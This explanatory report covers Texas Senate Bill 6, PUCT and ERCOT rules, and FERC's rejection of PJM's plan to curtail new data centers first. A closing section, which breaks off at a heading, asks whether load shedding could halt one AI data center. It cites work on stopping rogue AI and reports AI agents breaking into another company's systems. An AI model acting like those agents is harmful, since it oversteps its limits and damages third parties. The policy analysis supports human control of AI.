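During the February 2021 storm, millions of Texans lost power while some nearby industrial sites kept running. Utilities also cut off gas facilities without knowing what they were, a problem Senate Bill 3 addressed. Four years later, lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 to address the concern that utilities might leave very large customers connected while homes lost power. It passed the state senate unanimously and the house 103 to 25, and took effect on June 20, 2025.

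The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains four provisions that may require a data center to stop drawing power from the grid. In July 2026 the PUCT approved an ERCOT rule that adds a fifth.

| Provision | Sites it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Curtailment protocol, section 39.170(a) | New customers at transmission voltage, connected after December 31, 2025 | During firm load shed |
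| Backup generators, section 37.0561(e) | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used its market services |
| Sites beside existing power plants, section 39.169 | New sites above 75 MW that share a plant's connection | In emergencies, on conditions the PUCT sets |
| Voluntary service, section 39.170(b) | Sites of at least 75 MW that sell reductions | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |
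| Ride-through rule | Data centers and crypto miners that ERCOT cleared to start up on or after November 15, 2025 | When ERCOT judges that a site poses an imminent risk |

### Curtailment during firm load shed

Section 39.170(a) is the part of the law closest to ordinary load shedding. It requires each utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to develop a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shed. Any equipment the protocol needs must be in place before the customer connects. According to an official bill analysis by the Texas Legislature, the customers install this equipment, but the law doesn't specify who buys it.

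The two exempt groups are critical gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers", a status for industrial sites where losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition. A data center doesn't get this exemption merely because hospitals or banks rely on its computers.

Section 39.170(a) does not contain the 75 MW threshold that appears in other parts of the law. News reports usually say the provision applies to loads of 75 MW or more, as Utility Dive did when the governor signed the bill. *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, describes the provision as covering every non-critical load that connects at transmission voltage after 2025. Under that reading, which fits the text, the provision also covers a new 40 MW data center on a high-voltage line.

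The law ensures that utilities can cut power to data centers, but it doesn't require them to cut data centers before homes. It sets no minimum notice and no limit on how long a site stays off, and it provides no payment. A data center that connected in 2024 falls outside the provision. Its utility could still open the breaker on its line under the older load-shedding rules, but nobody had to plan for this in advance.

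Advance planning could matter a great deal to households. Take the invented utility from the discussion of rotation, which has 3,500 MW of load to rotate. If ERCOT orders it to shed 1,400 MW, its unprotected customers are off 40 percent of the time. If the utility also serves 700 MW of new data centers and keeps them off throughout, the neighborhood feeders have to provide only the other 700 MW, and their customers are off 20 percent of the time. (The gain would be a little smaller in practice, because the data centers' own demand raises the utility's share of the total cut.)

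### Who holds the switch

Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes a "kill switch" that lets ERCOT disconnect data centers remotely. A 2026 Utility Dive article also says the law lets the grid operator disconnect them, but a 2025 Utility Dive report said utilities had that power.

The 2025 version is right about firm load shed. Section 39.170(a) requires ERCOT to ensure that every utility has a protocol, but it does not give ERCOT a breaker or a remote link to one. The utility must confer with the customer, "to the extent feasible", so that they can shed the load in a coordinated way.

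In practice, the order to cut power would pass through the usual chain of command, and a data center's utility would decide whether to disconnect it. ERCOT could order 5,000 MW of load shed without knowing which data centers would lose power.

The "kill switch" accounts fit the law as a whole better. Under the provisions on backup generators and on sites beside power plants, ERCOT can single out large customers instead of just ordering a cut of a certain number of megawatts. But even under the backup provision, ERCOT directs the utility, which then makes the customer act.

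Inside Climate News reports that data center companies lobbied for 24 hours' warning before ERCOT could turn off their power. They got it only in the voluntary service. Requiring 24 hours' notice for firm load shed would make it nearly useless in an emergency like the one in 2021, when ERCOT ordered the first cuts 65 minutes after declaring its first alert.

### Backup generators

Large data centers usually have generators on site. Section 37.0561(e) requires the operator of a new or expanded large site to tell its utility about these generators if together they can serve at least half of the site's demand and can't export power to the grid. The utility passes the information to ERCOT.

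ERCOT must set a threshold, before or during an energy emergency, at which it may warn these customers that they could receive an instruction. Once it has deployed all available market services except those that respond to frequency, it may direct the utility to require a site to either run its generators or curtail its load. Both options reduce demand on the grid, but a site that runs its generators may be able to keep computing.

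This provision comes closer than section 39.170(a) to having data centers disconnected before households. It applies once market services are exhausted, which can happen before any firm load shedding begins. ERCOT could therefore disconnect 2,000 MW of data centers and perhaps avoid rotating outages. Under the law ERCOT "may" do this, so it could also leave the data centers connected.

Under the law's definition of backup, a 300 MW site with 150 MW of generators is covered and one with 140 MW is not, even though the second site would have fewer computers running if a later firm load shed cut its power. The law also doesn't exempt the generators from emissions limits, so if running them would break those limits, the site has to curtail instead.

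ERCOT must count these reductions as firm load shed when it adjusts wholesale prices. Without an adjustment, ordering 2,000 MW of demand off the grid could make power look plentiful and lower prices during a shortage, when the incentive for generators to run matters most.

### Sites beside existing power plants

A data center can share a power plant's grid connection and use the plant's output directly. Under net metering, the meter records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. Sharing a connection can get a data center running sooner, but it may take an existing plant's output away from other customers.

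Section 39.169 requires the PUCT's approval when a new large load makes such an arrangement with a plant that was registered as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study the proposal once it has all the information it needs. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, deny it or attach reasonable conditions. If the commission misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The law exempts plants whose original registration included a data center on the site, and those whose majority owner was the customer's parent company at the start of 2025.

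The PUCT has written standard conditions for these cases. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, a site must be able to curtail completely within 30 minutes of an ERCOT emergency instruction, and it isn't paid for doing so. It also can't earn money from ERCOT's demand response programs or offer power from somewhere else instead of shutting down.

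### The Goodnight Wind order

The commission applied these conditions in July 2026 to a planned 260 MW AI data center in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. (White & Case dates the order July 24 and Utility Dive July 23.) Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, was developing the project with Google beside Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm. In March, Crusoe transferred the data center to Ensign, which replaced Crusoe in the case.

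This data center was the second at the wind farm. In April, the PUCT had required the first, at 265 MW, to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency. ERCOT wanted the same condition for the second, which would bring the combined curtailment to 525.5 MW behind a wind farm half that size. The companies called this double counting. They argued that Section 39.169 exists to make up for the generating capacity that an arrangement takes from the grid, and that shutting down the first data center already did that.

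The disagreement is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins.

| Data centers running | Site demand | Wind output | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 525 MW | 200 MW | Draws 325 MW |
| Only the second | 260 MW | 200 MW | Draws 60 MW |
| Neither | 0 MW | 200 MW | Supplies 200 MW |

The commission reasoned correctly that if only the first data center shut down, the second would absorb the wind power and none would reach other customers, as the middle row shows. But the companies were also right that shutting down the first one relieves the grid of 265 MW, about the wind farm's maximum output. The order does more than return the wind farm's output to the grid, since it would free 525 MW even on a calm night when the wind farm produces nothing.

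The law seems to let the commission require a data center behind the meter at a wind farm to reduce its load. The conditions the commission may impose include a load reduction by the customer "during certain events", and the law doesn't tie that reduction to the size of the plant. Another condition is tied to the plant's earlier capacity, but it covers only "dispatchable" plants, which can raise their output on demand, and wind farms normally can't. Any condition must be reasonable and necessary for reliability.

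ERCOT's wider concern was that developers would exploit a cap. A company could put a 1,000 MW data center beside a 50 MW generator and have to free up only 50 MW for the grid in an emergency. White & Case summarizes the concern as leaving most of the load "uncurtailable", which is too strong for a site connected after 2025, because section 39.170(a) would normally let the utility cut its power during firm load shed. But homes may also be losing power by then, and ERCOT wanted to be able to act sooner.

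Crusoe also objected that a 30-minute shutdown would cause hardware failures across its server clusters and could cause data loss. According to White & Case, the commission held that the grid's needs came first and that the companies had voluntarily accepted such risks in exchange for a faster connection. On this account, the commission did not have to decide whether the damage was likely.

Under the final terms, the data center must disconnect fully when ERCOT instructs it to in an emergency. Utility Dive reports that this means opening a physical breaker if necessary, and that the operator can volunteer for a faster, 10-minute response. The companies won a requirement that ERCOT give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", which helps them mainly in emergencies that develop slowly. The conditions also bind any future owner. Between three and five years after the order, the companies must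 ask the commission to decide whether to keep, change or drop the conditions.

The order also excludes the data center from the calculation of two local cooperatives' load-shedding shares. Otherwise the site would increase how many megawatts the cooperatives had to shed, even though it might already be off.

Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that this kind of project now essentially needs enough backup to operate without the grid for a meaningful period, though he called that an "untested assumption". He is watching a pending application from Amazon and Vistra for a data center campus next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. There, the commission would apply its conditions to a very different kind of generator, because a nuclear plant produces steady power around the clock.

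### Disconnecting a site that endangers the grid

Data centers can also threaten the grid by disconnecting too suddenly, as happened in Virginia in July 2026. When voltage dips briefly, their protective systems may switch them to backup power within milliseconds. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT has counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 MW of computing load tripped off this way.

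On July 9, 2026, the PUCT voted 5-0 for an ERCOT rule that requires data centers and crypto miners to stay connected through brief disturbances. A site that fails to do so doesn't face an immediate penalty. At ERCOT's request, its owner has 90 days to investigate, another 90 to draw up a plan, and 180 to carry it out. But if ERCOT judges that the site poses an imminent risk to local or system reliability, ERCOT can order it off the grid until the owner shows that the site complies. Utility Dive takes this description from Kenteel Engineering, which wrote about the rule the month before the vote.

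ERCOT could use this power without a shortage, even on a mild day with plenty of generation. The power applies to one named site and depends on a technical judgment about how that site behaves. To reconnect, the site has to fix its equipment.

The legal basis is weaker than that of Senate Bill 6. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that lawmakers had deliberately left retail customers outside ERCOT's authority. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial users, added that companies in the wholesale market agree to follow ERCOT's rules as a condition of taking part, but customers that only buy electricity have made no such agreement. That argument wouldn't have helped Crusoe, which had asked for a special arrangement and received it with conditions.

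Floyd Walker, a lawyer on the commission's staff, replied that ERCOT needed no explicit statutory authority because the commission could delegate its own. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that Walker compared the rule to home wiring regulations, which affect homeowners without regulating them. That comparison works for the equipment standards but is harder to apply to an order that keeps a business disconnected.

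The other objection is cost. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto miners, told Webb that its members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt to comply. The industrial group's lawyer said that the rule doesn't affect its members, but that they would sue if ERCOT imposed a similar one on them.

### Should data centers go first?

The argument for protecting households rests largely on the 2021 outages. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG, told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of those days, when millions of residential customers had no power while nearby industrial sites "hummed along". He wanted large customers to pose as little risk as possible to everyone else. NRG has a commercial interest in the rules, but his point about who lost power doesn't depend on it.

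New data centers may also make the next shortage larger. Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, expected ERCOT to have 35,000 MW of data center capacity by 2030 and estimated that up to half of it could provide some emergency support. That is up to 17,500 MW, compared with the 20,000 MW that ERCOT ordered off at the worst point of the storm. But much of this relief would only offset demand that the data centers had added.

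Companies have had mixed views of Senate Bill 6. Chris Crosby, who runs the data center builder Compass, saw the law as positive because it sets out what happens in emergencies that may last a few hours a year. The Data Center Coalition welcomed lawmakers' changes to the bill but said they didn't resolve all the industry's key concerns. One remaining worry is that a single site may host systems for health care, emergency services and banking, so disconnecting it could affect people far away. Section 39.170(a) leaves the utility and the customer to address this when they write the protocol.

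Kavulla was sure the mandatory program would ease strain on the grid in extreme weather. But he said the voluntary program should never cut customers off without notice, because data centers contain billions of dollars of sensitive equipment. He was unsure how many companies would join the voluntary program.

### Which rules are final, and has anyone used them?

The PUCT adopted its main standards for connecting large loads on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines from its March proposal. The proposal had included the backup-generator provision, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The commission could not drop that provision because Senate Bill 6 requires the standards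 to include it.

The conditions for sites beside existing plants are also in use, as the Goodnight Wind case shows, and the commission has approved the ride-through rule. The voluntary service was still in development in July, according to *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026). The status of the rules for curtailment during firm load shed is less clear. Inside Climate News reported in fall 2025 that the commission planned to propose them in February 2026. Until the commission and ERCOT specify what a protocol must contain, utilities have considerable freedom to decide how quickly they disconnect a data center and how much warning they give.

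White & Case and Utility Dive describe the new powers in detail, but neither reports that anyone has used them to disconnect a data center. A brief curtailment of one site might not make the news. There has also been little opportunity to use the powers, because Section 39.170(a) covers only customers that connected in 2026 or later, and the second Goodnight data center was still a proposal when the commission set its conditions.

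In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to review what they could already do to protect Texans from the effects of data centers. In July the PUCT and ERCOT asked lawmakers to expand their authority. In August Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect, and ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection process until the audit is finished. This delays new data centers but doesn't give anyone new authority to disconnect existing ones.

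## Why did federal regulators reject a plan to cut new data centers first?

Senate Bill 6 applies in Texas, where the state regulates both the grid operator and the utilities. PJM operates across many states, and FERC must approve its rules. In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to let it reduce demand from certain new data centers during a shortage, before calling on any other customers for emergency cutbacks. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority over retail customers and might be discriminatory.

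### A region short of capacity

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when it needs them, a commitment called capacity. It buys capacity at auction for "delivery years" that start on June 1. In its August filing with FERC, PJM (2026) reported that the auction for 2027/28 fell 6,623 MW short of the region's reliability requirement. The next auction fell 6,831 MW short, and both cleared at the highest price the rules allowed. Gayed (2026), an investment newsletter writer, states in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* that only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades cleared in the second auction.

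PJM's filing cites a forecast that peak demand will grow by 32,000 MW from 2024 to 2030, with 30,000 MW of that coming from data centers. The capacity requirement includes a margin for plant failures and extreme weather, so a capacity shortfall doesn't mean PJM will have to shed the same number of megawatts. But with less margin, PJM will use up its milder remedies sooner in a heat wave or a freeze.

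PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse service to large loads it couldn't supply reliably. FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). PJM was already working on another approach, which it first called "Connect and Manage". New data centers could connect without enough new generation to supply them, and PJM would then reduce their demand when power ran short.

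### How the service would have worked

PJM named the final version Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It was to start on June 1, 2027, and cover sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW that entered service after that date. To stop developers from splitting a campus into smaller pieces, PJM would count affiliated facilities within a mile of each other as one site.

A data center could avoid the service by contracting for enough new capacity to match its demand. The capacity had to add to PJM's supply, and its owner generally had to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive delivery years. A data center could also avoid the service if PJM assigned it capacity from a planned one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement.

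For each utility's area, PJM would work out how much new data center demand had no matching capacity. That amount would be the most it could order the area to cut under the service. Here are three invented areas, ignoring reserve margins:

| Area | New large loads | Matching new capacity | Most PJM could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 MW | 500 MW | 400 MW |
| B | 400 MW | 400 MW | 0 MW |
| C | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

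If PJM needed 300 MW of load reduction, it would direct area A's utility to provide it. The utility would choose which customers to cut under a load-reduction plan approved by its state. A data center with backup generators could switch to them and perhaps keep all its computers running.

PJM also proposed to pay data centers for the reductions. According to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, the maximum payment was half of PJM's "Non-Performance Charge Rate", the penalty rate for power plants that fail to deliver promised capacity. A data center could accept less or waive payment.

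Under a related change, PJM would have stopped buying capacity in its auctions, from 2029/30, for additional new data center demand that had no matching supply. This would have protected other customers from the price increases that such demand causes. It would also have made the order of cuts more important, because a data center still running in a shortage would be using capacity that PJM had bought for somebody else.

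### A new first step in an emergency

PJM works through a long sequence of remedies before ordering manual load dump, its term for manual load shedding. In an affidavit quoted by Power Magazine, Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, said PJM would first run the available power plants and use demand response that customers offer at a price. It would also cut certain power transfers and transmission services that it sells without a guarantee. If reserves were still too low, it could then call on the new data centers.

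PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a fact sheet, lists the emergency actions and the alert level for each one.

| Alert level | PJM's actions |
|---|---|
| EEA 1 | **Proposed: reduce new large loads that lack matching capacity** |
| EEA 1 | Pre-emergency load management, in which customers paid to be on call reduce demand |
| EEA 2 | Emergency load management; maximum output from generators; voluntary reductions; deployment of all remaining resources |
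| EEA 2 or 3 | Curtailment of non-essential load in buildings |
| EEA 3 | Emergency use of backup generation; voltage reduction; manual load dump |

At EEA 1 the grid can still meet demand, though its reserves are in doubt. Under the plan, a data center might have to leave the grid even if no household lost power and PJM had not yet called on factories it pays to be available for cuts. Pilong described the service as a step "prior to impacting existing customers". He also said PJM would not use it routinely. An auction shortfall would make the reductions available, he said, but dispatchers would order them only if conditions on the day required it.

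PJM called this a service that data centers would provide. But customers in ordinary demand response choose to sign up, whereas a data center without new capacity would have been subject to the plan automatically. PJM answered that the possibility of being cut was a condition of taking transmission service, and that data centers could avoid it by bringing new supply.

### The case for cutting new data centers first

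PJM mainly argued that new data centers were causing the shortage because they were arriving faster than power plants could be built. It therefore seemed fair to reduce their demand before that of customers the system had already planned for. The service would also let the data centers connect sooner, without waiting for new plants.

The Southwest Power Pool already had a comparable arrangement, Conditional High Impact Large Load Service, which FERC had accepted. It lets large loads receive power subject to interruption until they have enough generation or the necessary network upgrades.

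PJM also cited the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, whose signatories promise to build, bring or buy the supply they need. By July, 38 data center companies had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. PJM presented early cuts as a way to deal with companies that didn't bring enough supply. The pledge supports PJM's argument that data centers should pay for new capacity, but the companies that signed it did not clearly agree to lose power first.

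An earlier version of the plan had some support from state officials. In November 2025, staff at OPSI (2025), the association of utility regulators in PJM's states, backed limiting the cuts to utilities whose new large loads lacked capacity, but strongly preferred new supply or voluntary demand response. In a related case, Joint Consumer Advocates from Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to clarify curtailment rules while preserving the states' jurisdiction.

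The data center industry had objected from the start. When PJM released a version of the plan in August 2025, the Data Center Coalition said it "exceeds PJM's jurisdiction", according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. PJM's members didn't agree on an alternative. None of the 11 proposals in their June 2026 advisory votes won two-thirds support, and the next month PJM's board decided to go ahead with its own plan.

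### What FERC decided

FERC accepted the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of these customers, both effective October 12. It rejected the curtailment service, the rules for bringing new capacity and the change to the auctions.

In a passage Gayed quotes, FERC wrote that several provisions appeared to place obligations directly on new large loads, which are mostly retail customers. It objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

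PJM had tried to avoid this objection. In its filing, it said it would order an area to cut a set number of megawatts, while utilities and states would decide whose demand to reduce. It described the plan as "encouraging (but not mandating)" states to reconsider their own load-reduction plans.

Other parts of PJM's proposal weakened that defense. In a July summary, PJM (2026) said utilities "must implement" the service for new large loads without matching capacity. In its August filing, PJM said the registry would help identify which new large loads it could call on. In the invented area A, the entire 400 MW limit comes from data centers. The utility might have had a formal right to cut neighborhoods instead, but it would have struggled to justify doing so at EEA 1 to spare the customers for whom PJM had designed the service. FERC had good reason to conclude that PJM's rules would in effect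 determine which customers were cut.

FERC also said the plan might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). The Federal Power Act prohibits undue discrimination in services FERC regulates but allows different treatment for customers whose circumstances differ in a relevant way.

Under PJM's plan, if two neighboring 200 MW data centers had opened in May and July 2027 without bringing new capacity, only the later one would have faced the early cut, even though both would put the same strain on the grid during a heat wave. PJM argued that new large loads formed a separate class because they were driving the shortage, and that they could avoid the cuts by bringing supply. But the opening date is a crude way to assign responsibility, since data centers that opened in 2025 and 2026 also added to demand.

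At a July FERC conference on PJM's governance, commissioners had already stressed that state action was critical for deciding the order in which to curtail large loads, Power Magazine reports.

### Why the states control this choice

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which companies buy electricity to resell it. States regulate local distribution and retail sales to the people and companies that use the electricity. In rejecting PJM's plan, FERC wrote that the law "leaves to the states alone" the regulation of any sale other than wholesale, most notably retail sales, according to an extract in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

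A customer's size doesn't determine whether its purchase of electricity is retail or wholesale. A data center that buys 1,000 MW from its local utility for its own use is a retail customer, like a family in an apartment. The utility's purchase of that power through PJM's market is wholesale.

PJM can still order a manual load dump, which also cuts off retail customers, but the utility normally chooses which circuits to cut. The rejected plan would have selected customers based on when they connected and whether they had brought new capacity.

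FERC also has more authority when customers volunteer to use less power. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority to set what wholesale markets pay customers for doing so, even if those customers buy their electricity at retail.

FERC's December 2025 order on data centers that share a site with a power plant also relies on customers' agreement. It directed PJM to offer a temporary transmission service until network upgrades are finished. Customers who take that service for a data center agree to reduce its load before an emergency, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. Customers' ability to choose probably helps explain why FERC could approve early curtailment in that order and in the Southwest Power Pool but not in PJM's broader plan.

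### What states and utilities can still do

A state can still require its utilities to put data centers first on their load-shedding lists. It can also approve a retail tariff that lets a large customer connect sooner if the customer agrees to be cut off earlier. For many city-owned utilities and cooperatives, a city council or the utility's own board makes these decisions.

The registry that FERC accepted should make this easier. According to PJM's fact sheet, the registry would record each site's size, location and backup generation, and states and utilities would have access to it, subject to confidentiality rules. Virginia's State Corporation Commission had announced workshops on load-reduction rules before PJM's August filing.

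State rules would not fully replace the rejected service. Placing data centers first on a load-shedding list protects households during manual load dump, but PJM doesn't reach that step until EEA 3. To reduce data center demand at EEA 1, a utility would need a tariff, contract or state rule that allows it. The rules could also vary by state. If Virginia put data centers first and Ohio did not, households in Ohio could lose power in the same shortage while data centers there kept running.

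In July and October 2026, the Energy Department tried an alternative to disconnection, issuing emergency orders that sought to move data centers to their backup generators. As under Senate Bill 6, a site with enough generators can leave the grid and keep computing. A 300 MW site with only 200 MW of generators must also shut down 100 MW of equipment to relieve the grid as much as disconnection would. PJM's emergency sequence includes backup generation only at EEA 3, while the service that FERC rejected could have used data centers' generators at EEA 1.

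### What PJM filed next

FERC's decision leaves PJM free to submit a revised plan. In June, FERC ordered regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. In August, PJM said its response would include transmission services for large loads "willing and able to limit" how much power they draw, which would depend on customers' agreement. In November, PJM proposed studying connection requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That could help match new demand with new supply before either connects.

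PJM's effort to buy more capacity is also behind schedule. FERC accepted the Reliability Backstop Procurement on September 29 but suspended it until February 28, 2027, while it considers who should pay. PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day and had to delay the auction (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Any new power plants funded through the auction are unlikely to be ready by June 1, 2027, when the first delivery year with a capacity shortfall begins.

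## Could these procedures lawfully be used against one chosen facility?

PJM wanted to cut certain data centers first because power was short, whereas some people who worry about advanced AI want to be able to disconnect a data center because of what its computers are doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to shut down a data center quickly, for example if an AI there has gone rogue or someone is using it for a large cyberattack. The paper describes this as fairly simple while the AI is confined to data centers. It mentions shutting down parts of the electrical grid only as a last resort against an AI that has spread to many ordinary computers, and says this option needs more research.

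*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, makes the proposal closest to selective load shedding. It suggests giving authorities the legal power to curtail electricity to specific AI facilities in declared emergencies, with clear triggers, evidence thresholds, time limits, logs and later review. The essay cites load shedding as proof that society already controls electricity in a crisis, but acknowledges that nobody designed it for AI safety. Governments wouldn't need most of this new authority if existing rules already allowed them to cut power to a chosen facility.

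AI law doesn't provide the authority to cut power to one chosen facility. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none in force covered the power supply. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down a system after a serious incident, but it gives the Secretary no power over the utility that supplies the company.

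Officials have already used a law written for another purpose to stop AI products. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An official who wanted to stop a data center might consider repurposing load-shedding procedures in the same way.

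### What the definitions allow

NERC's glossary defines an "Emergency" as an "abnormal system condition" in which automatic equipment or operators must act at once to stop or contain a loss of transmission equipment or generation, where that loss could make the bulk electric system less reliable.

The definition is about harm to the grid, so a data center steadily drawing its usual 300 MW is not an abnormal system condition, even if its software endangers thousands of people. NERC wrote that the purpose of the first version of EOP-011 was to address the effects of "operating Emergencies", capitalizing the word because it is a glossary term. The load-shedding plans that EOP-011 requires are therefore for emergencies that meet the definition.

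An "Operating Instruction" is "a command by operating personnel responsible for the Real-time operation" of the interconnected bulk electric system. Its aim must be "to change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of an Element or Facility of that system. (An Element is a device such as a circuit breaker, a transformer or a line.)

This definition limits who can give the command and what it can be about, but not why it is given. Neither a governor nor an AI regulator can issue an Operating Instruction. But if a control-room operator agrees to a governor's request and tells a utility to open a breaker on the high-voltage network, that command fits the definition whatever the operator's reason was.

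Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, limits the purpose these procedures can serve. It defines "reliable operation" as operating the parts of the bulk-power system "within equipment and electric system thermal, voltage, and stability limits" so that "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures of such system will not occur" because of a sudden disturbance or the unexpected failure of part of the system.

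Under section 215, a reliability standard is a requirement that provides for reliable operation. NERC therefore can't write, and FERC can't approve, a standard that requires utilities to disconnect a data center because its AI is helping someone build a weapon. Section 215 also doesn't authorize either body to set standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services". TOP-001 and IRO-001 require operators to protect reliability, but that requirement can't extend beyond what the statute allows.

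The statutory definition limits what the standards can require, but it doesn't directly prohibit an operator from taking other actions. An operator who disconnects a site for no reliability reason can't use the standards to justify it, but may not have violated any of them.

Whether an operator can lawfully use these procedures against one facility depends on its reason for acting. The example here is a 300 MW data center that gets its power through its own substation on the high-voltage network. The table shows four situations in which somebody might want that power cut off.

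| Situation | Who could order the cut under NERC's standards | Rule most likely to be broken |
|---|---|---|
| The site endangers the grid | Transmission operator or reliability coordinator | None, while the danger lasts |
| Power is short, and the site goes first | A grid operator orders megawatts and the utility picks the site | State rules on equal treatment, or the utility's own plan |
| The grid is fine, and an official asks | Nobody | The utility's tariff and its duty to serve |
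| The emergency is a pretext | A reliability coordinator or transmission operator, by misusing its authority | EOP-011's conditions for an alert, tariffs, and laws against false reports |

### The facility endangers the grid

Suppose thousands of processors at the site start and stop together, so its demand swings by 150 MW every few seconds. Voltage at nearby substations swings with it and approaches a limit. This is an abnormal condition that needs immediate action, and the site's location and size are the reason to choose it over others.

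Either the transmission operator or the reliability coordinator can order the utility to open the breaker. The utility may refuse only if complying would be impossible, unsafe, damaging to equipment or illegal. The data center has no say under the current standards, though its staff could call the control room and offer to hold demand at a steady 100 MW. If that would fix the problem in time, the operator would have little reason to disconnect the data center completely.

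The operator breaks no rule by ordering this cut, but the justification lasts only as long as the danger. If the owner fixes the equipment on Tuesday and the utility keeps the site off until Friday, the utility needs other authority for those three days. Texas's ride-through rule provides it by letting ERCOT keep a hazardous site off until the owner shows that it complies.

AI behavior could also bring a site within these rules. The disturbances that section 215 covers include a "cybersecurity incident", meaning a malicious act or suspicious event that disrupts, or is an attempt to disrupt, the devices and networks essential to running the grid. An operator could plausibly argue that disconnecting the data center would prevent a grid failure if AI agents there were breaking into the utility's substation controls, but not if they were attacking a bank.

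Even if the grid were under attack, the operator would need evidence that the attack came from this site and that cutting its power would help. Control-room staff can see voltages and power flows but not what a customer's computers are doing. They would have to rely on cybersecurity specialists, who might still be tracing the attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

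### Power is short, and this facility goes first

Now suppose the shortage is real, the reliability coordinator has declared an EEA 3, and the utility must cut 320 MW as its share. Its dispatchers disconnect the data center, which yields 300 MW, and get the other 20 MW from a few neighborhood feeders.

Every megawatt of this cut helps the grid, so the cut has a reliability purpose. The regional operator asked for 320 MW, and EOP-011 leaves the choice of circuits to the utility. Nobody above the utility ordered it to disconnect the site. If the regional operator had named the site, the utility could have objected only if state rules protected the site or another ground for refusal applied.

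The utility could still have violated its own plan. If the plan lists the site as a critical load, or puts it last because an abrupt outage would damage equipment, the utility needs to explain why it disconnected the site first.

State law is the bigger obstacle because it generally forbids utilities to give some customers an unreasonable preference over others. It allows different treatment when customers differ in a relevant way, and there are several such differences in a shortage. In a freeze, the data center's 300 MW might instead heat 60,000 homes drawing 5 kilowatts each. The data center can also be switched off with one command and may have its own generators. A utility that chose it for these reasons would have a good defense. The defense would be much weaker if a manager had cut the same load with the same breaker because he distrusted the company's AI.

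Proving the motive would be difficult. The way the utility carried out the cut could provide better evidence:

- **Size.** If the utility's share was only 120 MW, disconnecting the site would shed 180 MW more than the grid operator asked for.
- **Duration.** The site stays off after the operator has told utilities to restore power.
- **Comparison.** A similar data center next door, on the same terms of service, keeps its power in every shortage.

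None of these would be conclusive. For example, a dispatcher in a hurry may cut more load than needed because opening one large breaker is faster than opening 15 small ones.

A state can avoid the argument about motive by deciding the order of cuts in advance. Texas has partly done so by requiring curtailment protocols for new large customers. Québec goes further in one respect by classifying customers by what they compute. According to *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, the province's utility, Hydro-Québec, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency computing. It can cut these customers to 5 percent of their recent peak (15 MW for a 300 MW site) with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

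The essay also mentions that Kazakhstan's state electricity provider cut off cryptocurrency miners when its grid was under strain. Québec is the better model for a lawful cut, since customers there know the terms before an emergency begins. Both examples are still about electricity, though, and neither involves cutting off a computer because its output was dangerous.

### The grid is fine, and an official asks

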